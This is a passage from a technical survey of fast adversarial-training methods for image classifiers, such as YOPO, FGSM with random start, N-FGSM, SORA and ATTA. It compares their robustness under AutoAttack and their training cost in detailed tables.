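This YOPO network may have had too little training. YOPO-5-3 makes five full passes per batch and plain FGSM training makes two, yet the YOPO run took less time than the 101 minutes FGSM needed, so it must have run for roughly a quarter as many epochs. Results also varied by several points between runs. The test casts doubt on YOPO's reliability under a new schedule, but doesn't establish how robust a well-tuned YOPO network can be.

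Park and Lee also report YOPO results on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images. They give the same figures for both datasets, 51.45% clean accuracy and 13.94% AutoAttack accuracy, which looks like a copying error. Zhang and colleagues' own experiments included no dataset harder than CIFAR-10.

### Attacks on hidden features

A backward pass to the pixels also produces the gradient at every hidden layer. An attack can use these gradients to perturb the network's internal features as well as the image, with almost no extra computation.

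In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow and colleagues had doubts about perturbing a network's hidden values instead of its input. If those values have no upper limit, training can make them so large that a perturbation of fixed size no longer matters. Goodfellow and colleagues found that perturbing the input usually worked better.

In *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2017) perturbed hidden features without extra passes. They saved the gradients from one batch and applied their signs to the hidden features of the next, which usually belonged to images of other classes. They mainly aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary images, and they tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

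Park and Lee used hidden features specifically to make one-step adversarial training reliable. Their method, SLAT, runs the clean images forward and backward once and records the gradients at the input and at two early hidden layers. It then runs the images forward again, adding a perturbation of 8/255 in the direction of the gradient's sign at all three places, and updates the weights. To a first approximation, this adds a penalty to the loss:

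$$\sum_{k} \eta_k \,\|\nabla_{h_k} L\|_1$$

Here $h_k$ is the set of features at layer $k$ and $\eta_k$ is the size of the perturbation there. The penalty makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in these features. According to Park and Lee, it also keeps the loss closer to linear, as one-step attacks require.

| Dataset and training | Clean | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 87.4% | 0.0% | 101 |
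| CIFAR-10, SLAT | 85.9% | 44.6% | 105 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-7 | 84.9% | 48.7% | 383 |
| CIFAR-100, SLAT | 59.6% | 23.0% | 102 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-7 | 59.6% | 26.0% | 392 |
| TinyImageNet, SLAT | 48.8% | 16.4% | 786 |
| TinyImageNet, PGD-7 | 48.9% | 18.8% | 3,098 |

SLAT took about a quarter as long as PGD-7 and lost two to four points of robust accuracy, with no loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and hardly any on the other two datasets. When Park and Lee moved the two hidden perturbations to later layers and kept the one on the input, robust accuracy fell to 0%. Perturbing early and late layers together gave 43.6% under AutoAttack, slightly less than perturbing the early ones alone. Park and Lee suspect that keeping the loss linear matters most for the parts of the network that start at early layers, since those parts include all the later layers.

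Training against hidden-feature attacks can also add robustness, but it takes more computation. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) found that adversarially trained networks remained easy to fool through their hidden layers. They continued training such networks for one to five epochs with two PGD attacks per batch, one on the image and one on a hidden layer. Two epochs of this raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD-100 to 53.0%, compared with 46.2% after two more epochs of standard adversarial training. They didn't test with AutoAttack, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Their largest images came from Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine. Researchers later attacked the hidden states of language models in a similar way.

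### Reusing activations between attack steps

YOPO fixes in advance which computation to skip. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (Hou, Gao and Liu, 2025) instead proposes Spiking-PGD, which skips a layer's forward computation at any attack step where that layer's input has barely changed since the previous step.

Hou and colleagues measured these changes in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In an adversarially trained network, the values entering each layer changed by 1% to 9% at the start of the attack, and by less than 1% per step after a few steps. In an ordinary network, the values entering some layers still changed by about 10%. Skipping should therefore become safer as training makes the network more robust.

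For a linear layer $A$ with input $a_t$ at attack step $t$, the output is

$$o_t = o_{t-1} + A(a_t - a_{t-1})$$

If the relative change $\|a_t - a_{t-1}\| / \|a_t\|$ is below a threshold $\rho$, Spiking-PGD drops the second term and reuses $o_{t-1}$. This stored output does not depend on the current input, so no gradient would pass through it. Spiking-PGD therefore multiplies the incoming gradient by $A^\top$ as usual, which means it still does the backward computation.

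Gradients are harder to reuse than activations. Even after the opening steps, they changed by up to 20% per step at some layers of the adversarially trained network, and by more than 70% in the ordinary one. This could be a problem for methods such as YOPO that freeze a gradient over several steps.

For adversarial training, Hou and colleagues started with a threshold of 0.1 and lowered it to zero over 200 epochs, at a rate set by $\lambda$, so the attacks were approximate and took little compute at first but later became exact. The table also includes a run with a constant threshold.

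| Training | Clean | Robust | Share of full computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 80.2% | 48.8% | 100% |
| Decaying threshold, λ = 3 | 81.1% | 48.9% | 56% |
| Constant threshold, 0.025 | 80.5% | 48.8% | 45% |
| Decaying threshold, λ = 2 | 82.3% | 47.5% | 44% |
| Decaying threshold, λ = 1 | 85.3% | 43.7% | 28% |

Hou and colleagues claim comparable performance with 30% of the original computation, but their detailed results don't support this. The run that used 28% lost five points of robust accuracy, and matching standard training took about 45%.

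Even 45% overstates the saving, because it counts the layer operations that the method still ran but not the backward work. If the forward part of each attack step takes 0.45 units and the backward part still takes 1, PGD-10 training falls from 23 units to 17.5, a saving of about a quarter. Hou and colleagues give no training times, and deciding layer by layer what to skip may slow down a graphics processor. They tested adversarial training only on CIFAR-10, but also ran the attack by itself on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and two academic citation networks.

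### Finding sensitive directions without input gradients

Johnson and Rim remove the attack from training. They use a penalty that relies on the network's structure to find directions in which the network's output is especially sensitive, without computing a gradient with respect to the pixels.

The method starts from the fact that ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}(z + |z|)$. For any given $z$, taking absolute values has the same effect as a Householder reflection, which mirrors a vector in a plane. ReLU can then take the form

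$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = (I - vv^\top)\,z$$

where $v$ is a vector of length 1 that depends on $z$. Substituting this at every layer splits the network into a part that is the same for all images and a correction that depends on the image. In a network with $L$ layers, the correction acts along at most $L-1$ directions, and Johnson and Rim call the result a low-rank Householder expansion.

They find the matching directions in the output by taking the change that ReLU makes at one layer and passing it through the remaining layers with their ReLUs removed. The penalty is high if adding a random multiple of such a direction to the output would change the predicted class. Training then needs extra forward computation but no backward pass beyond the usual one to the weights.

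Johnson and Rim checked whether these directions matter to real attacks. At a radius of 0.1 relative to the image's overall size, AutoAttack fooled an ordinary MNIST network on 28.0% of test images. Removing the expansion's seven directions, out of 784 dimensions, from the perturbations reduced this to 9.2%, while removing seven random directions reduced it only to 25.4%.

An epoch with the penalty takes about as long as PGD training with 2.8 steps would, so the natural comparison is PGD-3 training.

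| AutoAttack radius | Ordinary | Penalty | PGD-3 | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall size, 0.02 | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Overall size, 0.1 | 71.5% | 88.5% | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| Each pixel, 0.1 | 25.0% | 70.1% | 86.5% | 88.7% |
| Each pixel, 0.15 | 0.0% | 12.6% | 38.4% | 47.8% |

The penalty matches PGD-3 up to a radius of about 0.02 and PGD-40 up to about 0.012, but even the ordinary network is nearly 99% accurate at those radii, so the test hardly distinguishes the methods. At larger radii, PGD-3 is clearly more robust with almost the same amount of computation, probably because the expansion is accurate only near the original image.

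All these results come from a small MNIST network. In a deeper network, the penalty needs a direction for every ReLU layer, and a straightforward implementation does forward work roughly proportional to the number of layers for each evaluation. Johnson and Rim point out that the calculations share many layers and could run in a single sweep, but their timings don't include that improvement.

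## One-step training with a random start (2020 to 2026)

Free training and YOPO both make several full passes on each batch, partly because one-step attacks had a poor record. FGSM training takes only two passes, and in 2020 Wong and colleagues found that it could produce models that resist PGD if each attack started from random noise. They got the idea from free training, where they suspected that the carried-over perturbations helped simply because they weren't zero.

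### The algorithm

For a radius $\varepsilon$, one update goes as follows:

1. Draw a starting change for every pixel value, uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.
2. Run the perturbed images forward, and backward to the pixels.
3. Move each pixel value by $\alpha = 1.25\varepsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip the total change to the radius.
4. Run the result forward, run backward to the weights, and update them.

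Wong and colleagues count an epoch of one-step training with a random start as two ordinary epochs. A more precise count is 1.67 ordinary epochs, because each image takes 5 forward-pass units instead of 3.

They tested the choices in steps 1 and 3 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, training a ResNet-18 for 30 epochs. They measured the robust scores against PGD-50 with ten random restarts.

| Start | Step size | Clean | Robust |
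|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

With a step of 8/255, about half the pixel changes end at the edge of the allowed range. A step of 10/255 raises this to about 62% and makes the attack stronger. With a step of 16/255, all of them end at the edge, as in plain FGSM, and the model loses its robustness again.

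Tramèr and colleagues had already tried a random start in 2017, with poor results. Their version first moved every pixel value up or down at random by half the radius, then took a gradient step of the same length. Wong and colleagues repeated this on MNIST with ten random seeds, and robust accuracy averaged 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36 points. Starting from uniform noise within the full radius instead raised the average to 72.9%. Also lengthening the gradient step to the full radius raised it to 86.2%, with a standard deviation below one point.

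Since training with a weak attack might produce a network on which PGD merely fails to find adversarial examples, they also tested small MNIST networks with mixed-integer programming, an exact method that can prove no perturbation within a given radius changes the prediction. At a radius of 0.1, it verified 96.8% of test images for the one-step network and 96.7% for a network trained with PGD-40. The calculation was too large at the training radius of 0.3, where the two networks scored 88.8% and 89.9% under PGD. The one-step network later scored 82.9% under AutoAttack, while Madry's original PGD network, which has a different design, scored 88.5%. The two methods may therefore differ more at 0.3 than the PGD scores suggest.

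### Savings from the attack and from the schedule

Wong and colleagues reported training a robust CIFAR-10 classifier in six minutes, against 80 hours for the original PGD-7 run. Most of the speedup came from several techniques borrowed from DAWNBench, a competition for training ordinary networks quickly and cheaply, rather than from the change in attack.

A cyclic learning rate rises linearly from zero to a maximum and then falls back to zero, which lets CIFAR-10 networks converge in tens of epochs instead of hundreds. Mixed precision does much of the arithmetic in 16 bits. Both were applied to all three training methods to find the fewest epochs that reached 45% accuracy under PGD.

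| Training | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Minutes | Minutes in the original recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 10 | 105 | 17.5 | 4,966 |
| Free, m = 8 | 80 | 13 | 17.4 | 674 |
| FGSM, random start | 15 | 25 | 6.3 | – |

The fair way to measure the attack's contribution is to compare total training times, which are 17.5 minutes with PGD-7 and 6.3 minutes with FGSM, a factor of 2.8. An FGSM epoch is 4.1 times as fast as a PGD-7 epoch, but FGSM needs 1.5 times as many epochs.

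The new recipe alone made PGD-7 training 284 times as fast. Fewer epochs account for a factor of about 20, and a smaller network probably accounts for most of the rest.

The 45% target also favors the one-step attack, because PGD-7 improved further beyond that level. PGD-7 reached 50.7% after 40 epochs and 68.8 minutes, while FGSM reached 46.1% after 30 epochs and 12.2 minutes. Wong and colleagues call FGSM training as effective as PGD training, which is true compared with Madry's original 45.8% but not with PGD-7 on their own schedule.

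### Fifteen epochs on ImageNet

For ImageNet, they added progressive resizing, which trains on small images first and larger ones later. They ran six epochs at 160 pixels, six at 352 pixels, and three on whole images, which took 20, 53, and 96 minutes per epoch respectively. The run took 12.1 hours, about half the 24 hours that fifteen epochs on whole images would have taken. They also exempted the batch normalization layers from weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

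All runs in the table used a ResNet-50 and four RTX 2080 Ti cards.

| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Robust, 2/255 | Clean, 4/255 | Robust, 4/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 60.9% | 43.4% | 55.5% | 30.2% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 4 | 64.4% | 43.3% | 60.4% | 31.1% | 52.2 |

The comparison of 12 hours with 52 slightly favors FGSM training, because the FGSM run used mixed precision while the free run used 32-bit arithmetic. Mixed precision shortens free training by 26%, to 38.8 hours, but shortens FGSM training by only 17%, from 14.6 hours to 12.1. When both use mixed precision, FGSM training is 3.2 times as fast, but its clean accuracy is 3.5 to 5 points lower.

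That advantage comes almost entirely from making fewer passes over the data. Free training made 92 full passes at 25 minutes each, while FGSM made 30 at an average of 24 minutes. Wong and colleagues then ran free training with the fast schedule and the same number of passes as FGSM, using m = 3 and a radius of 4/255. It reached 27.8% at best, compared with 30.2% for FGSM. They note that they hadn't tuned the schedule for free training, so it might do better.

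### What happens in catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the ablation are cases of catastrophic overfitting, which happens very abruptly. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% under PGD but jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM. Until then, the PGD loss had never been more than 5% above the FGSM loss, so the one-step attack had been nearly as good as the multi-step one.

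The usual explanation is that the loss stops being locally linear. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the image, $p$ its signs and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. For an FGSM step of length $\alpha$,

$$L(x+\alpha p) \approx L(x) + \alpha\,\|g\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, p^\top H p$$

If the loss curves downwards along the step, the last term is negative. The loss rises to a peak and then falls, and a long step ends past the peak. Training lowers the loss at the end of the step but may not lower the peak.

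Teymourian and colleagues measured this pattern in a collapsed CIFAR-10 network. It classified 91.3% of images correctly under FGSM at 5/255 but only 38.2% at 3/255, although a shorter step should do less damage. They call this epsilon overfitting because the network has learned to resist particular step lengths. Under PGD at 3/255, the network classified 0.2% of images correctly.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured local linearity as gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradients at an image and at a randomly perturbed copy. It equals one when the loss is linear and is close to zero when the two gradients are unrelated. Alignment fell sharply when the collapse occurred. The collapse also occurred in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters, so it doesn't require depth.

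### Why the random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought a random start worked by giving the network more varied examples, spread over the whole allowed range. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD-10 and moving every finished perturbation to a corner of the range, where each pixel value changes by the full radius. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD-10. Training examples therefore don't need to be spread over the inside of the range, at least for multi-step training.

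Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. The random change and the gradient step partly cancel, and clipping removes some of the rest. Averaged as a root mean square, the change per pixel value is

$$\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

For $\varepsilon$ = 8/255 and $\alpha$ = 10/255, this gives about 7/255. With early stopping, plain FGSM training with no randomness and a step of 7/255 scored 45.4%, against 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for a full step of 8/255.

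Later results suggest that the length of the perturbations isn't the only factor in collapse. N-FGSM, a variant that Pau de Jorge and colleagues proposed in 2022, starts from noise of up to twice the radius, adds a full FGSM step and doesn't clip the sum to the radius. A pixel value can therefore change by up to three times the radius in training. These perturbations are longer than plain FGSM's, yet N-FGSM collapses much less often. Teymourian and colleagues argue that variation in step length matters too, because a network can't easily learn to resist just one length if the length keeps changing.

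### Larger radii, longer runs and other networks

Doubling the length of the FGSM step doubles the linear term in its formula but quadruples the curvature term, so a larger radius makes a one-step attack less accurate even if the network stays the same. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that on CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to a radius of 6/255 and training with a random start worked up to 9/255, with 0% robust accuracy at 10/255. Early stopping prevented the drop to 0%, but at 16/255 random-start training still reached 22.2% robust accuracy, compared with 30.7% for PGD-10 training.

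Longer training is riskier because each update is another chance for the network to learn the shortcut, and Teymourian and colleagues note that most one-step methods can't recover after a collapse. Wong and colleagues list the number of epochs and the learning-rate schedule among the choices that can trigger a collapse. Their short schedule probably helped prevent one in their own runs.

Changing the network or dataset can be enough to make training with a random start collapse. Teymourian and colleagues tested the method at 8/255 on several networks, with three runs each. It scored 42.5% under AutoAttack on the type of ResNet-18 that Wong and colleagues had used. On a slightly different ResNet-18, it averaged 14.2% with a standard deviation of 20.0, consistent with one successful run and two collapses. It scored 0.0% on a wide residual network, and also on CIFAR-100 with the first ResNet-18.

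### Stopping early

The fix that takes the least computation is to stop training when the collapse occurs. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one training batch and ended the run if accuracy had suddenly dropped. This check adds less than 1% to the computation. With it, robust accuracy reached 38.9% for the zero start and 40.4% for the 16/255 step, but clean accuracy was only about 71% for both because training ended before the learning rate fell.

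Many later comparisons also avoid the effects of a collapse in robustness by keeping each network's best checkpoint, without drawing attention to it. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained more than 20 methods for 100 epochs each and kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images. Under this rule, even plain FGSM training scored 37.3% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. That score measures the network at its best and doesn't reflect any later collapse.

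### Penalties for a curved loss

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which adds their measure of linearity to the training loss:

$$L(x+\delta) + \lambda\,\big(1 - \cos(\nabla_x L(x),\, \nabla_x L(x+\eta))\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is random noise within the radius and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In CIFAR-10 tests, the penalty prevented the collapse at every radius up to 16/255.

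GradAlign's penalty takes more computation than a count of passes suggests. Teymourian and colleagues list three forward and two backward passes for GradAlign, one forward pass more than FGSM. But the penalty is made of pixel gradients, so computing its gradient with respect to the weights requires differentiating through a backward pass, which is computationally intensive. Pan and Yao measured 5,612 seconds for GradAlign on CIFAR-10 and 1,902 for FGSM with a random start. On TinyImageNet, GradAlign took 26% longer than multi-step PGD training, which removes the reason for using a one-step attack.

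ELLE avoids differentiating gradients. It picks two random points near the image and a third on the line between them, then penalises the squared difference between the loss at the third point and the value interpolated linearly from the losses at the other two. This takes less time but more memory, and it is less reliable. Three CIFAR-10 runs by Pan and Yao averaged 32.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Teymourian and colleagues found that the penalty could grow large enough to cause numerical overflow on wide networks.

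Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, penalise the error of the linear approximation at the attacked image itself:

$$\lambda\,\big|L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^\top \nabla_x L(x)\big|$$

They use the penalty both to choose the perturbation and to train the weights. In the better of two versions, they also stop the adversarial loss from falling below a set level, to reduce overfitting. An epoch took 1.5 minutes, compared with 1.3 for FGSM with a random start and 3.3 for GradAlign. This is surprisingly fast, since the penalty also needs the loss and its gradient at the clean image.

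Li and Yu's network scored 45.8% under AutoAttack, against 44.1% for GradAlign, 43.4% for PGD-7 and 46.4% for TRADES with ten steps. They say they match ten-step training with 3% of the computation, but that figure compares 30 epochs of their method with 100 of TRADES. Per epoch, their method uses 11% as much computation. Their PGD-7 baseline also looks weak. It scored 43.9% under PGD-50 with ten restarts, nearly seven points below the PGD-7 network that Wong and colleagues had trained in 40 epochs, so the 100-epoch schedule probably made it less robust.

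### Noise instead of a penalty

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, simplified GradAlign in two stages. They first compared the network's raw class scores at the two points instead of the gradients, which halved the training time and gave better results. They then found that they could drop the comparison and keep only the noise, provided they added it to the image itself and not just to the starting perturbation. N-FGSM uses nearly the same idea and needs no more passes than plain FGSM.

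The table combines pass counts from Teymourian and colleagues with CIFAR-10 measurements from Pan and Yao. Pan and Yao trained the one-step methods with softened labels and weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights over training. NuAT penalizes the difference between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images.

| Training | Forward and backward passes | Seconds, 100 epochs | Peak memory | AutoAttack |
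|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 2 and 2 | 1,902 | 1.4 GB | 43.1% |
| N-FGSM | 2 and 2 | 1,941 | 1.4 GB | 47.8% |
| GradAlign | 3 and 2 | 5,612 | 2.0 GB | 48.0% |
| ELLE | 3 and 2 | 2,943 | 2.5 GB | 32.5% |
| NuAT | 4 and 2 | 2,937 | 1.9 GB | 50.1% |
| PGD, weight averaging | K+1 of each | 7,027 | 1.4 GB | 50.5% |

In these results, N-FGSM has by far the best trade-off between robustness and training time among the simple repairs. It takes 2% longer than the random start and comes within 0.2 points of GradAlign. NuAT nearly matches PGD here, but on CIFAR-100 it scored 14.4%, compared with 26.9% for PGD.

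### SORA and the adaptive step size

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, tries to estimate where the peak in the loss lies and keep the attack from overshooting it. Setting the derivative of the quadratic approximation to zero gives the best step length:

$$\alpha^* = -\frac{\|g\|_1}{p^\top H p}$$

Computing $H$ directly would cost far too much. But the backward pass for the weight update can also give the gradient at the attacked image, $g' \approx g + \alpha H p$, as in free training. Substituting it removes $H$:

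$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - v}, \qquad v = \frac{p^\top g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

When the loss is linear, the two gradients agree, $v$ is one, and the step can be as long as the limit allows. As the loss becomes more curved, $v$ falls and the step shortens. In practice, SORA replaces the $\alpha$ in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and caps the step at twice the radius. At a radius of 8/255, the cap applies until $v$ drops below about 0.68.

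The gradient $g'$ is not available in time for the current attack, so SORA uses a moving average of $v$ from earlier batches. It then draws a separate step length for each pixel value, uniformly between zero and $\alpha^*$, and adds the resulting step to a random start without clipping the sum to the radius. SORA takes two forward and two backward passes and needs almost no extra memory.

A related measure, the cosine between $g$ and $g'$, can be used to detect collapse in any one-step method. In a plain FGSM run, it began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the FGSM and PGD scores visibly separated. Teymourian and colleagues suggest that an older method, which switches to PGD after a collapse, could use this cosine instead of repeated PGD tests to determine when to switch.

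On CIFAR-10, SORA's adaptive rule set the step to the longest allowed length in all but a few early batches, and SORA's results were about the same as N-FGSM's. On PathMNIST, the set of medical images, the rule adjusted the step constantly. Removing the rule cut PathMNIST accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.6% to 17.2%, while replacing the random step lengths with a fixed one made almost no difference (45.4%).

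Teymourian and colleagues call SORA the only fast method that matches or beats the best in every setting with one set of hyperparameters, but their detailed results don't fully support this. With a wide network on TinyImageNet, SORA's accuracy under AutoAttack was 14.3%, compared with 16.6% for N-FGSM. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 16/255, SORA's accuracy was two points lower than N-FGSM's under PGD-10 but six points higher on clean images. SORA's main strength is that it didn't collapse in any of their settings, whereas N-FGSM collapsed on PathMNIST.

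### AutoAttack scores for the fast methods

Free training, YOPO and fast FGSM were originally evaluated with slightly different PGD attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* made the results comparable by running AutoAttack on the networks, using CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 8/255.

| Network | Clean | Originally reported | AutoAttack |
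|---|---|---|---|
| YOPO, wide network | 87.2% | 48.0% | 44.8% |
| PGD-7 (Madry and colleagues), wide network | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| FGSM with random start, ResNet-18 | 83.3% | 46.1% | 43.2% |
| Free training, wide network | 86.1% | 46.2% | 41.5% |

All four lose robustness, and free training loses the most, 4.7 points. The ranking is weak evidence about the methods themselves, since FGSM came third with a much smaller network. Madry's network is also a weak baseline for multi-step training. A larger network that Leslie Rice and colleagues trained in 2020 with PGD and early stopping scored 53.4% in the same evaluation.

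A comparison by Teymourian and colleagues holds the network fixed. These are AutoAttack scores for a ResNet-18 at 8/255, averaged over three runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 42.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Free, m = 8 | 42.2% | 19.5% | 31.6% |
| GradAlign | 42.5% | 20.7% | 0.8% |
| N-FGSM | 44.0% | 21.8% | 1.9% |
| SORA | 43.8% | 21.6% | 35.5% |
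| PGD-2 | 42.3% | 20.7% | 40.8% |
| PGD-10 | 46.2% | 22.9% | 50.7% |

### When one step is enough

On the two CIFAR datasets, N-FGSM and SORA score one to two and a half points below PGD-10, using about a fifth of the computation. They also beat PGD-2, which takes an extra forward and backward pass. The gap to PGD-10 is about the same on a wide network, where N-FGSM scored 45.3% on CIFAR-10 and PGD-10 scored 47.2%. On TissueMNIST, another set of medical images, N-FGSM nearly matched PGD-10, scoring 48.2% compared with 48.6%.

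More elaborate one-step methods can perform about as well as multi-step training on standard datasets. LIET, which removes information about the label from the attack's starting point, did best in Pan and Yao's tests. It scored 50.0% on CIFAR-10, 26.6% on CIFAR-100 and 19.9% on TinyImageNet, against 50.5%, 26.9% and 19.8% for PGD with weight averaging, and took 33% to 40% as long. FGSM-PGI, which starts from perturbations saved earlier in training, did almost as well as LIET. Pan and Yao helped to develop LIET, so an independent test would be useful.

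The claim that one-step methods can surpass PGD training is well supported only against PGD without weight averaging, which scored just 44.3% on CIFAR-10. With weight averaging, PGD led on both CIFAR datasets, and LIET led on TinyImageNet by only 0.1 points, which is within the variation between runs.

Vision transformers may be less prone to collapse. When Teymourian and colleagues trained a small one on CIFAR-10, it scored 21.9% under AutoAttack with plain FGSM training and 22.2% with PGD-2. All the scores were low, which they expected because transformers usually need far more data. On PathMNIST, however, the transformer trained with plain FGSM scored 8.0%, compared with 25.7% for SORA and 43.1% for PGD-2.

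PathMNIST is the clearest case where one step isn't enough. With a ResNet-18, even SORA trails PGD-10 training by 15 points, and tuning the other methods doesn't solve the problem without much more computation. Halving N-FGSM's step raised its accuracy against PGD-10 on PathMNIST from 18.8% to 37.1%, but the same setting lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 48.7% to 39.8%, so each new dataset may need its own search. By the finer count, a search with five one-step runs takes 25 units per image per epoch, more than the 23 for a single PGD-10 run.

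## Reusing perturbations from earlier epochs (2020 to 2026)

A PGD attack is strong because it takes several steps, but those steps can be spread across epochs. Standard adversarial training discards each perturbation after the weight update and starts again the next time the image comes up. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method called ATTA, which keeps the perturbation and adds a few new steps to it in every epoch. ATTA-k takes k steps per epoch. The starting point comes from an earlier epoch, but every new step uses the current network's gradient, unlike attacks precomputed on other models.

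### How well attacks transfer between epochs

The method depends on an attack still working after the network has trained for another epoch. To test this, Zheng and colleagues adversarially trained a network, saved it after each of the last few epochs, and attacked the final version with perturbations computed on the three versions before it. They scored transfer by error rate and by loss, with 1 meaning that an attack works as well on the final version as on the version it was computed on. Both scores were above 0.93 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Attacks from networks trained with other random seeds transferred less well.

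One experiment spread an attack over several epochs, taking one step on each saved version of the network. On CIFAR-10, one step in each of ten epochs raised the loss as much as 12 PGD steps on the final network. On MNIST, one step in each of 40 epochs matched 35 PGD steps. The attacks lost very little strength, but these networks had trained on ordinary PGD attacks. In ATTA, the network also trains on the stored perturbations, which probably weakens them faster.

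Perturbations also overlap between epochs in text classifiers. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compared one-step perturbations of 1,000 film reviews in successive epochs and found the same sign in 77% to 97% of dimensions, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Its method starts each new perturbation with the signs from the previous epoch and random magnitudes.

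### The ATTA algorithm

Random crops and flips complicate the reuse of image perturbations. CIFAR-10 training usually adds a border of four pixels to each 32-by-32 image, cuts a random 32-by-32 window out of the result, and mirrors it half the time. That gives 81 window positions and 162 possible views, so a perturbation from the last epoch almost never lines up with the new view. Zheng and colleagues solve this by storing the perturbation for the whole padded image:

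1. Give every padded image a small random perturbation of the same size, 40 by 40 pixels.
2. Choose a crop and flip, and apply them to both the image and its stored perturbation.
3. Take k PGD steps from that perturbation, keeping the total change within the radius.
4. Update the weights on the result.
5. Undo the flip and write the new perturbation back to the part of the padded image it came from.
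6. Every ten epochs, replace all the stored perturbations with small random ones.

ATTA resets its perturbations because the weights change quickly early in training, which makes the first perturbations useless later. The resets also limit how strong the attack can become. With a reset every ten epochs, an ATTA-1 perturbation has had an average of 5.5 attack steps when the network trains on it.

Aligning the old perturbation with each image's new crop and flip raised ATTA-1's accuracy under PGD-20 from 42.6% to 51.0%. Training without crops and flips gave 41.6%. The misaligned run had higher clean accuracy than the aligned one (91.7% against 85.7%), as one would expect from training on a weak attack.

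In TRADES, the attack normally maximizes the difference from the model's output on the clean example. Because that output changes from epoch to epoch, Zheng and colleagues also changed the attack to maximize the loss on the fixed label instead, which raised robust accuracy from 52.1% to 54.5%.

### ATTA's savings and robustness

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a wide residual network, a radius of 0.031 (about 8/255) and one RTX 2080 Ti.

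| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 87.5% | 47.1% | 46.8% | 2,027 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.5% | 47.7% | 47.2% | 640 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.4% | 48.2% | 47.7% | 335 |
| ATTA-1 | 85.7% | 51.0% | 48.2% | 134 |
| ATTA-3 | 85.4% | 52.6% | 50.8% | 267 |
| ATTA-10 | 83.8% | 54.3% | 52.6% | 690 |
| TRADES, ten steps | 84.1% | 56.6% | 55.4% | 2,028 |
| TRADES with ATTA-1 | 85.0% | 54.5% | 52.7% | 199 |
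| TRADES with ATTA-3 | 84.2% | 56.4% | 54.9% | 320 |

ATTA-1 trained 15 times as fast as PGD-10, but only part of that speedup comes from reuse. ATTA-10 takes as many attack steps per batch as PGD-10 but finished 2.9 times as fast, so a factor of about three must come from the 40-epoch schedule and other differences between the programs. Cutting the attack steps from ten to one gave the remaining factor of 5.1, close to the 4.6 that the finer count predicts. The shorter schedule may also have helped robustness, since models memorize their training images during long PGD runs.

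ATTA-1's lead over PGD-10 also shrinks from 3.9 points to 1.4 when the test attack takes 100 steps instead of 20. The TRADES runs are more convincing, because ATTA with three steps per epoch came within half a point of the ten-step version under PGD-100.

On MNIST, ATTA-1 reached 96.3% accuracy against a PGD-40 attack after 297 seconds of training, while PGD-40 training reached 96.2% after 3,933 seconds. One-step PGD training reached 15.8%, but it is a poor baseline because the step size was 0.01 and the perturbation radius was 0.3, so a single step could hardly move away from its starting point. ATTA-1 never reset its perturbations on MNIST, so it could build them up over 60 epochs.

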